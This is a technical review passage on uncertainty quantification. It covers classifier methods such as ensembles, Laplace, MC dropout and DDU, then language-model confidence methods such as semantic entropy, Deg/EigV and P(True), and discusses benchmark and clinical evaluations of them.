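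Most of the costlier methods produce several probability distributions for the same input. Let $p_1, \dots, p_M$ be the distributions from $M$ models and $\bar p$ their average. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

It is 0 when one class is certain and 1 bit when two classes are equally likely. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, set out the usual way to split the entropy of the average:

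$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p)}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one model's distribution is from the average distribution. Expected entropy is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if we knew which model was right, so researchers use it as the aleatoric part. Mutual information is the uncertainty that knowing this would remove, on average, and researchers use it as the epistemic part.

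Two hypothetical pairs of models estimate the probability of a disease. Both models in the first pair output 0.5, while in the second pair one outputs 0.99 and the other 0.01. The entropy of a 0.99 to 0.01 split is $-0.99\log_2 0.99 - 0.01\log_2 0.01$, or about 0.08 bits.

| | Both output 0.5 | One outputs 0.99, the other 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
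| Expected entropy (aleatoric) | 1 bit | 0.08 bits |
| Mutual information (epistemic) | 0 bits | 0.92 bits |

Software that displayed only the average would show the same result for these two patients, even though finding out which model is right would almost settle the second patient's diagnosis and would not help with the first's.

### Bayesian neural networks and the Laplace approximation

A conventional network has one fixed value for each weight, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over the weights instead. The developer chooses a prior distribution $p(w)$, and the training data $D$ turn it into a posterior $p(w \mid D)$, which favours weights that explain the data. A prediction averages over the posterior:

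$$p(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_m)$$

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large network. A common substitute, the mean-field approximation, gives every weight its own normal distribution, independent of the others. Training then adjusts two numbers per weight, a mean and a standard deviation, to fit the data without moving too far from the prior. To make a prediction, the software repeatedly draws a random set of weights and runs the network. Hofman and colleagues used 100 draws, so each prediction took about 100 times as much computation as an ordinary one.

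The draws yield both terms of the entropy decomposition. However, weights in a real network often compensate for one another, and independent distributions cannot represent this dependence. The results also depend on the prior, which is hard to choose for millions of weights with no individual meaning. A variant that needs less computation treats only the last layer as random.

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that someone has already trained. It measures how sharply the training loss curves around the trained weights $\hat w$ and uses a normal distribution as the posterior:

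$$p(w \mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}(\hat w,\, H^{-1})$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, including the prior's contribution. The more steeply the loss rises when a weight changes slightly, the better the data determine that weight and the narrower its distribution. The full matrix has one entry for every pair of weights, which is far too many for a large network, so developers often apply the method to the last layer only. This needs no retraining, and drawing last-layer weights adds little computation when the model runs.

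The approximation covers only the neighbourhood of one solution, so it cannot represent a different network that fits the data just as well. The last-layer version also cannot distinguish an unfamiliar scan from a familiar one if the earlier layers turn both into the same internal features.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Many networks are trained with dropout, which sets a random share of their internal signals to zero at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one signal. Software normally switches dropout off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same input many times and treats the results as predictions from different models. The entropy decomposition then applies to these predictions.

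If the network already has dropout, Monte Carlo dropout adds no computation to training and needs only a small change to the code. In use, it multiplies the computation by the number of passes. Hofman and colleagues used 100 passes in their comparison and dropped half the signals in each. The method also makes an ordinary classifier's output vary between runs on the same input, unless the software averages enough passes or fixes the random numbers.

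The disagreement between passes depends partly on the dropout rate. At a rate near zero, the passes would agree on almost any input, including a meaningless one. Developers usually set this rate to improve accuracy, so there is little reason to expect it to also give the right amount of uncertainty.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks, each trained from different random starting weights and with the training examples in a different order. The networks should agree where the data largely determine the prediction and disagree elsewhere. The system averages their probabilities, which often improves accuracy too, and calculates the mutual information from their disagreement.

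An ensemble typically has five to ten members. Ten members need roughly ten times the training, memory and run-time computation of one network, though they can run in parallel. Wimmer and colleagues warn that so few members are a sparse sample of the possible networks, which particularly affects the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Members can also make the same error.

Ensembles can use less compute by sharing parts of the network, but sharing reduces the diversity they depend on. Hofman and colleagues tested an ensemble of ten separate final layers on one shared network. On CIFAR-10, its epistemic uncertainty estimates distinguished familiar from unfamiliar images no better than chance (AUROC 0.50).

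The uncertainty estimate also depends on how the software summarises the disagreement between members. The credal wrapper takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives to each class, and considers every distribution within those limits. Its estimate of epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in that set. If nine members output 0.99 for a disease and one outputs 0.01, mutual information is about 0.41 bits, but the credal estimate is 0.92 bits because one outlying member widens the range as much as five would. The credal estimate is therefore more sensitive to rare disagreement, but also to one badly trained member.

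### Evidential networks

An evidential network outputs an amount of evidence for each class in a single pass, as the chest X-ray system of Ghesu and colleagues does for two outcomes. For $K$ classes with evidence $e_k$, the same formulas become

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad \text{epistemic uncertainty} = \frac{K}{S}$$

Training rewards evidence for the correct class and penalises unsupported evidence. The method takes about as much computation to train and run as an ordinary network.

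A label identifies the correct class but not how much evidence the network should assign to the case, so that amount depends heavily on the penalty. Hofman and colleagues set the penalty's final weight at 1.0 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for ImageNet, so two reasonable settings differed by a factor of 100. A related design, the posterior network, bases the evidence on an estimate of how many training cases of each class lie near the input in the network's internal features, but it needs a good estimate of that density.

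Evidential methods are nevertheless popular in medicine. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Lechuga López, Elsharief et al., 2025) lists applications that include eye images, surgery and the grading of prostate cancer. Needing only a single pass is convenient in a clinic, and a developer can tune the penalty on cases from the intended use. However, this tuning does not show how the network will respond to kinds of cases that are missing from the tuning data.

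### Distance from the training data

A more direct way to detect an unfamiliar input is to measure how far it lies from the training data. Comparing raw pixels works badly, because a scan shifted by a few pixels would look very different. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) compares the features that a network computes just before its final layer:

1. The developer trains one network with spectral normalisation, a constraint that limits how much each layer can stretch distances.
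2. The software runs the training images through the network and fits a normal distribution to the features of each class.
3. For a new image, it computes how probable the features are under those distributions. A low value signals epistemic uncertainty.
4. The entropy of the network's ordinary probabilities serves as the aleatoric estimate.

DDU needs one training run, one extra pass over the training data and one pass for each prediction. A related method, DUQ, measures the distance to a central point for each class. Another, SNGP, replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training data. All three constrain the network during training, so a buyer generally can't add them to a finished product. DDU's distributions can be fitted to the features of an unmodified network, but the distances may then be less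 informative.

These methods fail when the features leave out what makes an input unusual. A network that learned to separate pneumonia from healthy lungs may ignore a fracture in the same picture, and the features would then look ordinary.

### Predicted variance for numerical outputs

Some systems predict a number, such as the minutes left in an operation. A network can output both a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each case, and the developer trains it with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood:

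$$L = \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\ln \sigma^2$$

A higher variance reduces the first term, which penalizes the error, but increases the second. For an error of 10 minutes, the loss is lowest at a variance of 100, or a standard deviation of 10 minutes. By minimizing this loss, the network learns which operations are hard to predict. The extra output requires almost no additional computation.

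This variance is an aleatoric estimate, and it may be too small on an unfamiliar case. An ensemble can add an epistemic part. The total variance is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. If three networks predict 50, 60 and 70 minutes, each with a standard deviation of 10, the average variance is 100 and the variance of the means is about 67. The total is about 167, a standard deviation of about 13 minutes.

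During training, the network can label difficult cases as noisy early on and then barely learn from them. This happens because the gradient for each case with respect to the predicted mean is $(\mu - y)/\sigma^2$, so a case with a predicted variance of 100 has a gradient 100 times smaller than one with the same error and a variance of 1. Errors caused by a lack of learning then look aleatoric. A variant of the loss called beta-NLL reduces this effect by giving high-variance cases more weight.

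*HybridFlow* (2025) compared these training methods on three datasets. The aleatoric and epistemic estimates were strongly correlated under the standard loss and somewhat less so under beta-NLL. The paper's own method had the lowest or nearly the lowest correlation. But a low correlation is weak evidence of success, because two sets of random numbers would also be uncorrelated.

### Objections to separating the two terms

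The entropy decomposition is correct mathematics. The dispute is about whether its terms measure what their names suggest.

Wimmer and colleagues object that mutual information is not highest when the learner knows least. If every probability of disease between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, a common way to represent complete ignorance, the mutual information is only 0.28 bits. It rises to 1 bit if the probability is known to be either 0 or 1, with even odds, even though that learner has ruled out every value in between. Total entropy is 1 bit in both cases because it depends only on the average probability. Wimmer and colleagues concede that the uncertainty about the patient's outcome may be equal in the two cases. Their objection matters more to someone who uses mutual information to judge how much a model has learned.

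They also show that the aleatoric estimate depends on the model's epistemic uncertainty. Under complete ignorance, the true aleatoric uncertainty could be anything from 0 to 1 bit, but the formula gives a single value of 0.72 bits, with no indication that the true value is unknown.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* proves that the mutual information is not always the part of uncertainty that disappears with more training data, which rules out the common reading of epistemic uncertainty as both. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the confusion is wider, and that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for more than two concepts.

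Experiments also support this. Kirchhof and colleagues report that aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic ones, and that epistemic estimates predicted disagreement between human labellers about as well as aleatoric ones. If the two estimates measured separate things, the epistemic ones should have been clearly better at the first task and the aleatoric ones at the second. Larger networks may make the problem worse. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes "epistemic collapse", in which the epistemic estimate vanishes as networks grow.

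Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty sometimes works as intended. Hofman and colleagues tracked both estimates in a group of ten decision trees that learned continuously from simulated loan applications. When the applicants changed abruptly from older high earners to younger low earners, the epistemic estimate rose briefly, then fell as the trees learned about the new applicants. The aleatoric estimate stayed high because the labels were noisy. When the change was gradual, the epistemic estimate stayed almost flat. However, these trees received the correct answer after every case, which few hospital systems do.

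Such disputes are hard to settle because real datasets rarely come with the true amount of each kind of uncertainty. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) provides 13 partly synthetic datasets for which these amounts can be computed. For now, it is safer for a team to use mutual information as an alarm, after testing it on the kinds of unfamiliar case the team expects.

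### The probly benchmark

Hofman and colleagues tested 23 methods on two tasks. In the first, each method rejected the images with the highest uncertainty. The score is the accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over all rejection rates, so it depends on both the accuracy of the predictions and how well the method ranks images by uncertainty. In the second, each method used its epistemic score to distinguish familiar images from images of unknown classes, and AUROC measures how well it separated them. "Near" images of unknown classes resemble the training classes, and "far" ones differ more. Each result is the average of three runs.

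| Method | ImageNet: rejection | ImageNet: near | ImageNet: far | CIFAR-10: rejection | CIFAR-10: near | CIFAR-10: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.993 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.994 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Bayesian network | 0.930 | 0.748 | 0.778 | 0.982 | 0.828 | 0.835 |
| Laplace | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.993 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
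| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.990 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.997 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.997 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Evidential network | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.987 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
| Posterior network | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.989 | 0.837 | 0.887 |
| DDU | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.995 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
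| SNGP | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.991 | 0.847 | 0.884 |

On ImageNet, the ordinary network was highly competitive at rejection. The deep ensemble reduced the average error on accepted images from 7.3% to 6.5%, but required about eight times as much training. Its ten members were probably too similar, because they all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only through randomness in further training. On CIFAR-10, where each member started from its own random weights, the ensemble cut the average error from 0.7% to 0.3%. The ImageNet result alone therefore doesn't show that ensembles hardly help with rejection.

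Ensembles were better at spotting unfamiliar images, especially with the credal wrapper, which raised the AUROC for far images on CIFAR-10 from 0.928 to 0.952 using the same ten trained networks as the deep ensemble. A team that already runs an ensemble could try the wrapper with almost no extra work. On near images from ImageNet, however, the plain ensemble was hardly better than one network (0.783 against 0.777).

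The evidential methods were among the weakest on ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 they did worse than the ordinary network on every measure. One of them, the natural posterior network, had an AUROC of 0.22 on far CIFAR-10 images, so it usually assigned higher uncertainty to familiar images than to unfamiliar ones. These results do not contradict the gain that Ghesu and colleagues reported from withholding uncertain X-rays, since they tuned their system for that task. The results suggest that evidential scores should be tested on unfamiliar inputs before anyone relies on them for such inputs.

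Laplace matched the deep ensemble on far ImageNet images but did slightly worse than the ordinary network on CIFAR-10. Hofman and colleagues recommend ensembles to people who need good results on every task, and DDU to those who also need efficiency. However, DDU had an AUROC of only 0.681 on near ImageNet images, well below the ordinary network's 0.777. This weakness matters in practice because a system that sorts medical scans, for example, is more likely to receive an unusual scan than a photograph of a texture.

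The formula for disagreement also affected the results. Replacing entropy with a measure based only on each member's top class lowered the deep ensemble's AUROC on near CIFAR-10 images from 0.90 to 0.80, and Monte Carlo dropout's from 0.84 to 0.61. The top-class measure is zero whenever all members choose the same class, even if their probabilities differ greatly. A comparison of methods is therefore incomplete unless it states the formula used.

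A third task tested whether uncertainty estimates can be used to choose which cases people should label next. Epistemic uncertainty is supposed to suit this task because it should mark what the model could still learn. On one synthetic tabular dataset, an ensemble averaged 78.3% accuracy when cases were chosen by its epistemic score and 85.7% when they were chosen by its total uncertainty. An ordinary network with randomly chosen cases averaged 87.5%. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble reached 84.3% with either score. Hofman and colleagues point out that the result on the synthetic dataset may reflect poor estimates rather than a flaw in the idea.

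### A clinical test of disagreement

Results on photographs are only a rough guide to how a method will perform on hospital data. In *Inadequacy of common stochastic neural networks for reliable clinical decision support*, Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues (2024) studied two versions of a model that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. One was an ensemble of 33 networks and the other had two Bayesian layers. The data came from 21,139 patients at one medical centre in Boston and included 17 measurements, such as heart rate and oxygen saturation, over the first 48 hours. Both versions predicted well, with AUROCs of 0.868 and 0.862 for separating patients who died from those who survived, and both were well calibrated after correction.

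The researchers then discarded the half of the patients with the highest mutual information, the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. This raised the ensemble's AUROC by 0.056 and the Bayesian model's by 0.037. Discarding the half with the highest total predictive entropy instead raised them more, by 0.075 and 0.073.

Mutual information tends to be higher for probabilities near the middle, because softmax compresses differences near 0 and 1. A one-unit increase in the raw score moves a probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but only from 0.99 to 0.996. Discarding patients with high mutual information may therefore just discard those with middling probabilities. To remove this effect, the researchers grouped patients by predicted probability and rescaled the mutual information within each group. The gain fell to 0.014 for the ensemble and 0.002 for the Bayesian model, so disagreement was almost no help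 in identifying the worse predictions among patients with similar predicted risks.

Lindenmeyer and colleagues explain this with a small example. They trained networks on clusters of points that alternated between high and low values along a line, and then removed some of the clusters. The networks drew straight lines across the gaps. Training does not reward ensemble members for disagreeing where data are missing, so they may all fill the gap in the same way. The researchers conclude that neither method can reliably recognise patients unlike those in the training data.

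Their evidence does not fully establish this. The test patients came from the same dataset as the training patients, so there may have been little epistemic uncertainty to find, and the researchers did not test the models on another hospital's records. The results do show that a rise in performance after discarding uncertain cases does not prove that a method measures epistemic uncertainty. A fair test would compare the method with the ordinary predicted probability, as the researchers did.

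Later work supports part of the warning. The high correlations reviewed by Kirchhof and colleagues suggest that the same problem affects many methods. The *probly* benchmark results are mixed for subtler changes. With ImageNet, the deep ensemble's advantage over an ordinary network was smaller on near images than on far ones, but with CIFAR-10 it was larger. Neither dataset includes the cases that most worry Lindenmeyer and colleagues, patients whose measurements are individually ordinary but new in combination. However, Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles improved calibration under real shifts in medical images. Lechuga López and colleagues also describe deep ensembles as more effective than Bayesian networks for structured health records, but both papers they cite for this are from 2020, before the intensive-care study.

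Lindenmeyer and colleagues suggest methods that consider how far an input is from known cases. The benchmark results give only mixed support for this suggestion. SNGP did worse than an ordinary network on every measure, and DDU did well on CIFAR-10 but not on near ImageNet images.

### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends first on what the team can change. A hospital that buys a finished model may see only its probabilities, while the developer can retrain the model or build several models.

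| Access to the model | Compute available | Purpose | Method to try first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities only | Very little | Probabilities that suit a referral threshold | Temperature scaling | Overconfidence can return when the cases change |
| Trained weights and training data | One extra pass over the data | A warning about unfamiliar inputs | Last-layer Laplace | Gains varied between datasets |
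| Trained network with dropout | Many passes per prediction | A quick test of whether disagreement is useful | Monte Carlo dropout | Little or no gain over an ordinary network in the benchmark |
| Full control of training | One training run, one pass per prediction | A fast warning about very different inputs | DDU | Can miss unfamiliar inputs that resemble known ones |
| Full control of training | Several training runs and passes | Rejection and warnings about unfamiliar inputs | Deep ensemble, also with the credal summary | Members can share the same error |
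| Full control, numerical output | One training run | An error range for each case | Predicted variance | No reliable warning about unfamiliar inputs |
| Full control, numerical output | Several training runs | An error range that includes disagreement | Ensemble with predicted variances | Members can share the same error |

Teams can combine these methods. For example, they can fit a temperature to an ensemble's averaged probabilities, or use any of the scores in conformal prediction, which produces sets of answers with guaranteed coverage.

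An ordinary network with temperature scaling is a sensible starting point for deciding which cases to refer. A more resource-intensive method should outperform it on labelled cases from the intended use, at rejection rates the team can handle. If the purpose is to catch unfamiliar inputs, the test set should include them, such as scans from another manufacturer's machine or patients with a condition absent from the training data.

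## Methods for language models

A classifier assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list, but a language model gives only the probability of an exact wording, which is a poor guide to whether the text is true. Suppose a model puts 80% of its probability on answers that mean "the daily limit is 4 grams" and 20% on an answer that means "3 grams". If the first claim has four equally likely phrasings and the second has only one, each of the five sentences has a probability of 0.2, even though the first claim is four times as probable as the second under the model.

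Developers have tried to get around this by using the token probabilities more selectively, asking the model about its own answer, comparing several answers to the same question, or training a small classifier on the model's internal state. These methods differ greatly in the model access and computation they require.

### Token probabilities

The software computes a probability for every token it generates, so a score based on these probabilities needs no extra run of the model. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *UQLM*, describe an open-source package that offers several such scores. The simplest is the sequence probability, the product of all the token probabilities, which penalises long answers. Length normalisation corrects for this by taking the geometric mean:

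$$\bar p = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)^{1/T}$$

Perplexity, the score that did so differently under two sets of labels in the tests by Janiak and colleagues, is $1/\bar p$.

Averaging token probabilities can hide uncertainty about the one token that matters. Suppose a 20-token sentence states a dose, and the model gives 19 tokens a probability close to 1 but the dose token a probability of only 0.5. The geometric mean is $0.5^{1/20}$, or about 0.97. The minimum token probability is 0.5, which reveals the uncertainty about the dose. However, the minimum also drops when the model splits probability between two harmless phrasings, as it did between "Queens, New York" and "New York City" in the Feynman test.

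Other scores use the entropy of the next-token probabilities at each position. MARS weights each token by its contribution to the meaning of the answer, so a digit in a dose counts for more than the word "the". All these scores require access to the model's token probabilities, which some providers withhold.

### Asking the model about its answer

A developer can also prompt the model for a confidence estimate. One prompt can request an answer and a probability together, or a second prompt can request the probability after the model has answered. This works with any model and adds a few tokens or one short call. If the model outputs a phrase such as "fairly sure", someone has to use labelled cases to find out how often answers with that phrase are correct. A number needs the same check, because the model generates it token by token like any other text, and it may not match the share of correct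 answers.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced a related method called P(True):

1. The model answers the question.
2. A new prompt shows the model the question and its answer, and asks whether the answer is true or false.
3. The software reads the probability that the model assigns to the token "True".

P(True) gives a finer scale than a stated percentage, since models tend to favour round numbers. It needs token probabilities and one extra generation per answer. Ou and colleagues object that the score mixes two kinds of uncertainty, one from producing the answer and one from judging it. A low score may mean that the answer is doubtful or only that the model judges it poorly.

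A developer can instead have a different model judge the answer, since it may not share the first model's mistakes. The package by Bouchard and colleagues supports a panel of judges, each of which adds one model call. The judges can grade an answer on a scale with two, three or five levels, or with any number between 0 and 1.

The quality of stated confidence varies widely between models. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested the two-prompt version on factual questions with one correct answer. They measured how well each method ranked answers using the prediction–rejection ratio, which is 0 for rejecting answers at random and 1 for a perfect ranking. Stated confidence scored 0.855 with GPT-4.1, but 0.427 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.437 with Gemma-3-12B, two much smaller open models.

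### Agreement among sampled answers

If a model gives the same answer every time, it is more likely to be right than if its answers conflict. The difficulty is to recognise when two answers are the same, because the wording usually differs. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar addressed this in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) with a measure called semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed it further in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy* (2024). It works as follows:

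1. The software samples several answers to the same prompt at a temperature above zero.
2. A smaller language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, compares the answers. Two answers have the same meaning if each follows from the other.
3. The software puts answers with the same meaning into one group.
4. It gives each group $c$ a probability $p(c)$, either by adding up the sequence probabilities of its members or, if these are unavailable, by taking the group's share of the samples.
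5. It computes the entropy over the groups:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

Suppose that ten samples give the daily limit of a drug. Six mean 4 grams, three mean 3 grams and one means 2 grams, so the groups have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

A nat, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms, equals about 1.44 bits. If all ten answers used different words and the software did not group them, the entropy would be $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats, the highest possible value for ten samples. If the model gave the same wrong limit ten times, the answers would form one group with a probability of 1, and the semantic entropy would be zero.

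Before a team can apply a threshold from Chow's rule to an answer with a semantic entropy of 0.90 nats, it has to use labelled cases to find out how often answers with that entropy are correct, because entropy is not a probability. Ten samples also give only a rough measurement. If a model gives a different answer one time in ten, all ten samples will agree in 35% of cases ($0.9^{10}$). Agreement among ten samples is therefore not enough on its own to apply a referral threshold of 0.95.

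The grouping can fail too. "Paris" follows from "Paris, which lies on the Seine", but not the other way round, so a strict comparison puts these two answers in different groups. This happens more often with longer answers. Farquhar and colleagues break long texts into single claims and test each one separately.

**Deg and EigV.** Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2024), in *Generating with Confidence*, proposed measures that do not force every pair of answers to be either the same or different. The software gives each pair of answers a similarity $w_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, for example the average probability that each follows from the other. These similarities form a graph in which the answers are points and the similarities are the strengths of the links between them. The degree of an answer is the sum of its links, including the link to itself:

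$$d_i = \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_{ij}, \qquad U_{\text{Deg}} = 1 - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i$$

With $m = 10$ answers in groups of 6, 3 and 1, and similarities of exactly 0 or 1, the degrees add up to $36 + 9 + 1 = 46$, so Deg, the average dissimilarity between two answers, is 0.54. Each answer's confidence is its degree divided by the number of answers, $d_i/m$, which is 0.6 for "4 grams" and 0.1 for "2 grams".

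EigV estimates how many different meanings there are. It arranges the similarities in a matrix $W$ and the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix $D$, and computes the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of the graph's normalised Laplacian:

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}, \qquad U_{\text{EigV}} = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max(0,\, 1 - \lambda_k)$$

Each completely separate group produces one eigenvalue of 0, which adds 1 to the sum. In the example, EigV is 3. It would also be 3 for groups of 8, 1 and 1, although the model's answers would then agree with each other much more often. This greater agreement would lower Deg to 0.34.

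Both measures have an advantage over semantic entropy when meanings overlap. Suppose ten answers form two groups of five, with a similarity of 0.5 between answers from different groups. Semantic entropy must either merge the groups, which gives 0, or separate them, which gives 0.69. EigV is 1.33, which indicates between one and two meanings, and Deg is 0.25.

Sampling methods can work with text alone, but generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. Producing them in parallel limits the delay. Comparing the answers may then take up to 90 short runs of the smaller model, one in each direction for 45 pairs. Some versions of Deg and EigV avoid these runs by comparing the words in the answers, which takes very little computation but again measures differences in wording rather than meaning.

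Some methods combine agreement with self-assessment. BSDetector, for example, samples several answers, measures how far they contradict the original one, and adds the model's own judgement of whether that answer is correct.

### Probes trained on hidden states

A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called hidden states, before it computes any token probabilities. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a hidden state whether the answer is correct. To build one, a developer runs the model on questions with known answers, saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and position, and marks each answer as right or wrong. The probe can be as simple as

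$$p(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $h$ is the hidden state and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Once trained, the probe adds almost no computation. It needs access to the inside of the model, which rules it out for most users of hosted models, and it needs labelled answers. A variant learns to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. This removes the need for labels, but the variant may then inherit the failures of semantic entropy.

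Liang and colleagues argue that hidden states should reveal more about a model's uncertainty than its text does. The model computes its token probabilities from the hidden state, and the answers and their meanings come from those probabilities. Each step can lose information about the model's uncertainty but cannot add any. In their example, a small model gave consistent but wrong answers to a mathematics question, while its hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. This is one illustrative case, and information in the hidden state is useful only if the probe has learned to extract it. A probe trained on trivia questions may rely on features that are irrelevant to questions about drug doses.

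The table summarises the access and cost of the methods.

| Method | Access needed | Extra cost per answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability scores | Token probabilities | Usually none | React to wording or length |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens or one short call | Quality varies widely between models |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short call | The model may repeat its mistake when judging |
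| Another model as judge | Text only | One call per judge | The judge may be wrong as well |
| Semantic entropy, Deg, EigV | Text only, or token probabilities for one version of semantic entropy | Several full answers and the comparisons between them | Miss errors that the model makes every time |
| Probe | Hidden states, and usually labelled answers | Almost none after training | May fail on new kinds of question |

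### A comparison of 21 methods

In June 2026, Ou and colleagues published a comparison of 21 methods, including most of those above but no probes. The tasks came from TriviaQA (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (164 short programming problems). The models were small versions of Qwen3 (1.7 and 4 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion), and the much larger DeepSeek-V3. The small models answered once directly and once after writing out their reasoning. The researchers tested 16 methods on the direct answers and added five that need written reasoning.

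They then ranked the methods by their average performance on seven measures of ranking, calibration and selective answering. Deg and EigV came first both when the models answered directly and when they wrote out their reasoning. With direct answers, the plain sequence probability was next, ahead of stated confidence and P(True). With written reasoning, sequence probability dropped ten places, perhaps because the length and style of the reasoning affected it, and semantic entropy rose six. The five methods designed for written reasoning came near the bottom.

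The average ranking does not show the large differences between tasks and models. The table gives the AUROC of six methods for the larger version of each small model, with written reasoning. EigV's AUROC was within 0.01 of Deg's throughout.

| Method | Qwen3-4B: trivia | Qwen3-4B: maths | Qwen3-4B: code | Llama-3.2-3B: trivia | Llama-3.2-3B: maths | Llama-3.2-3B: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
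| Sequence probability | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Stated probability | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| P(True) | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Deg | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| BSDetector | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.52 |

Deg did well on trivia and mathematics, but BSDetector beat it on mathematics with both models. On code, most methods performed close to chance, with margins of error of about 0.05 because the test has few problems. The results on code were probably poor because a model trained to compare sentences cannot detect whether two programs do the same thing. Running the programs on the same inputs and comparing the results would be a more natural test of agreement.

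With direct answers, the ranking of the methods could reverse from one model to another. On trivia with Qwen3-4B, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.86 and sequence probability 0.85, well above Deg at 0.76. With Llama-3.2-3B on the same questions, Deg scored 0.84 and P(True) scored 0.49, no better than chance. A team that chose P(True) because it worked on one model could therefore get useless estimates on another of similar size.

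Calibration varied as much as discrimination. On trivia with written reasoning, Deg had an expected calibration error of 0.13 with Qwen3-4B and 0.05 with Llama-3.2-3B. P(True) had larger errors, 0.45 and 0.14, even though, unlike Deg, it is a probability.

The evidence on a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, is more limited. The researchers could apply only seven text-based methods to it, tested it only on direct answers, and left it out of the overall ranking. Deg had an AUROC of 0.57 on trivia, 0.41 on code and 0.68 on mathematics, where BSDetector reached 0.81. Deg and EigV had the best average across four small models, but the paper's claim that they "consistently outperform" the other methods is therefore too strong.

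The average is also flawed because the methods do not seem to have been scored on the same answers. For direct answers to mathematics questions with Qwen3-4B, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.61 and stated probability 0.59, so they ranked answers about equally well. But the accuracy of the accepted answers, averaged over all rejection rates, was 6% for sequence probability and 31% for stated probability. Two methods that rank the same answers about equally well could not differ this much. Asking the model to state a probability likely changed the prompt, and therefore the answers. Six of the seven measures in the overall ranking, all except AUROC, depend or can depend directly on how many answers are right, so some methods may have gained or lost places for reasons unrelated to uncertainty.

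The same caution applies to the benefit of written reasoning. Ou and colleagues report that such reasoning improved the average ranking scores by 33% on mathematics and 4.5% on trivia, and lowered them by 2% on code. Part of the gain on mathematics comes from more accurate answers, which raise two of the three ranking scores. But AUROC, which does not depend on accuracy in this way, also improved, for example from 0.52 to 0.87 for Deg with Qwen3-4B.

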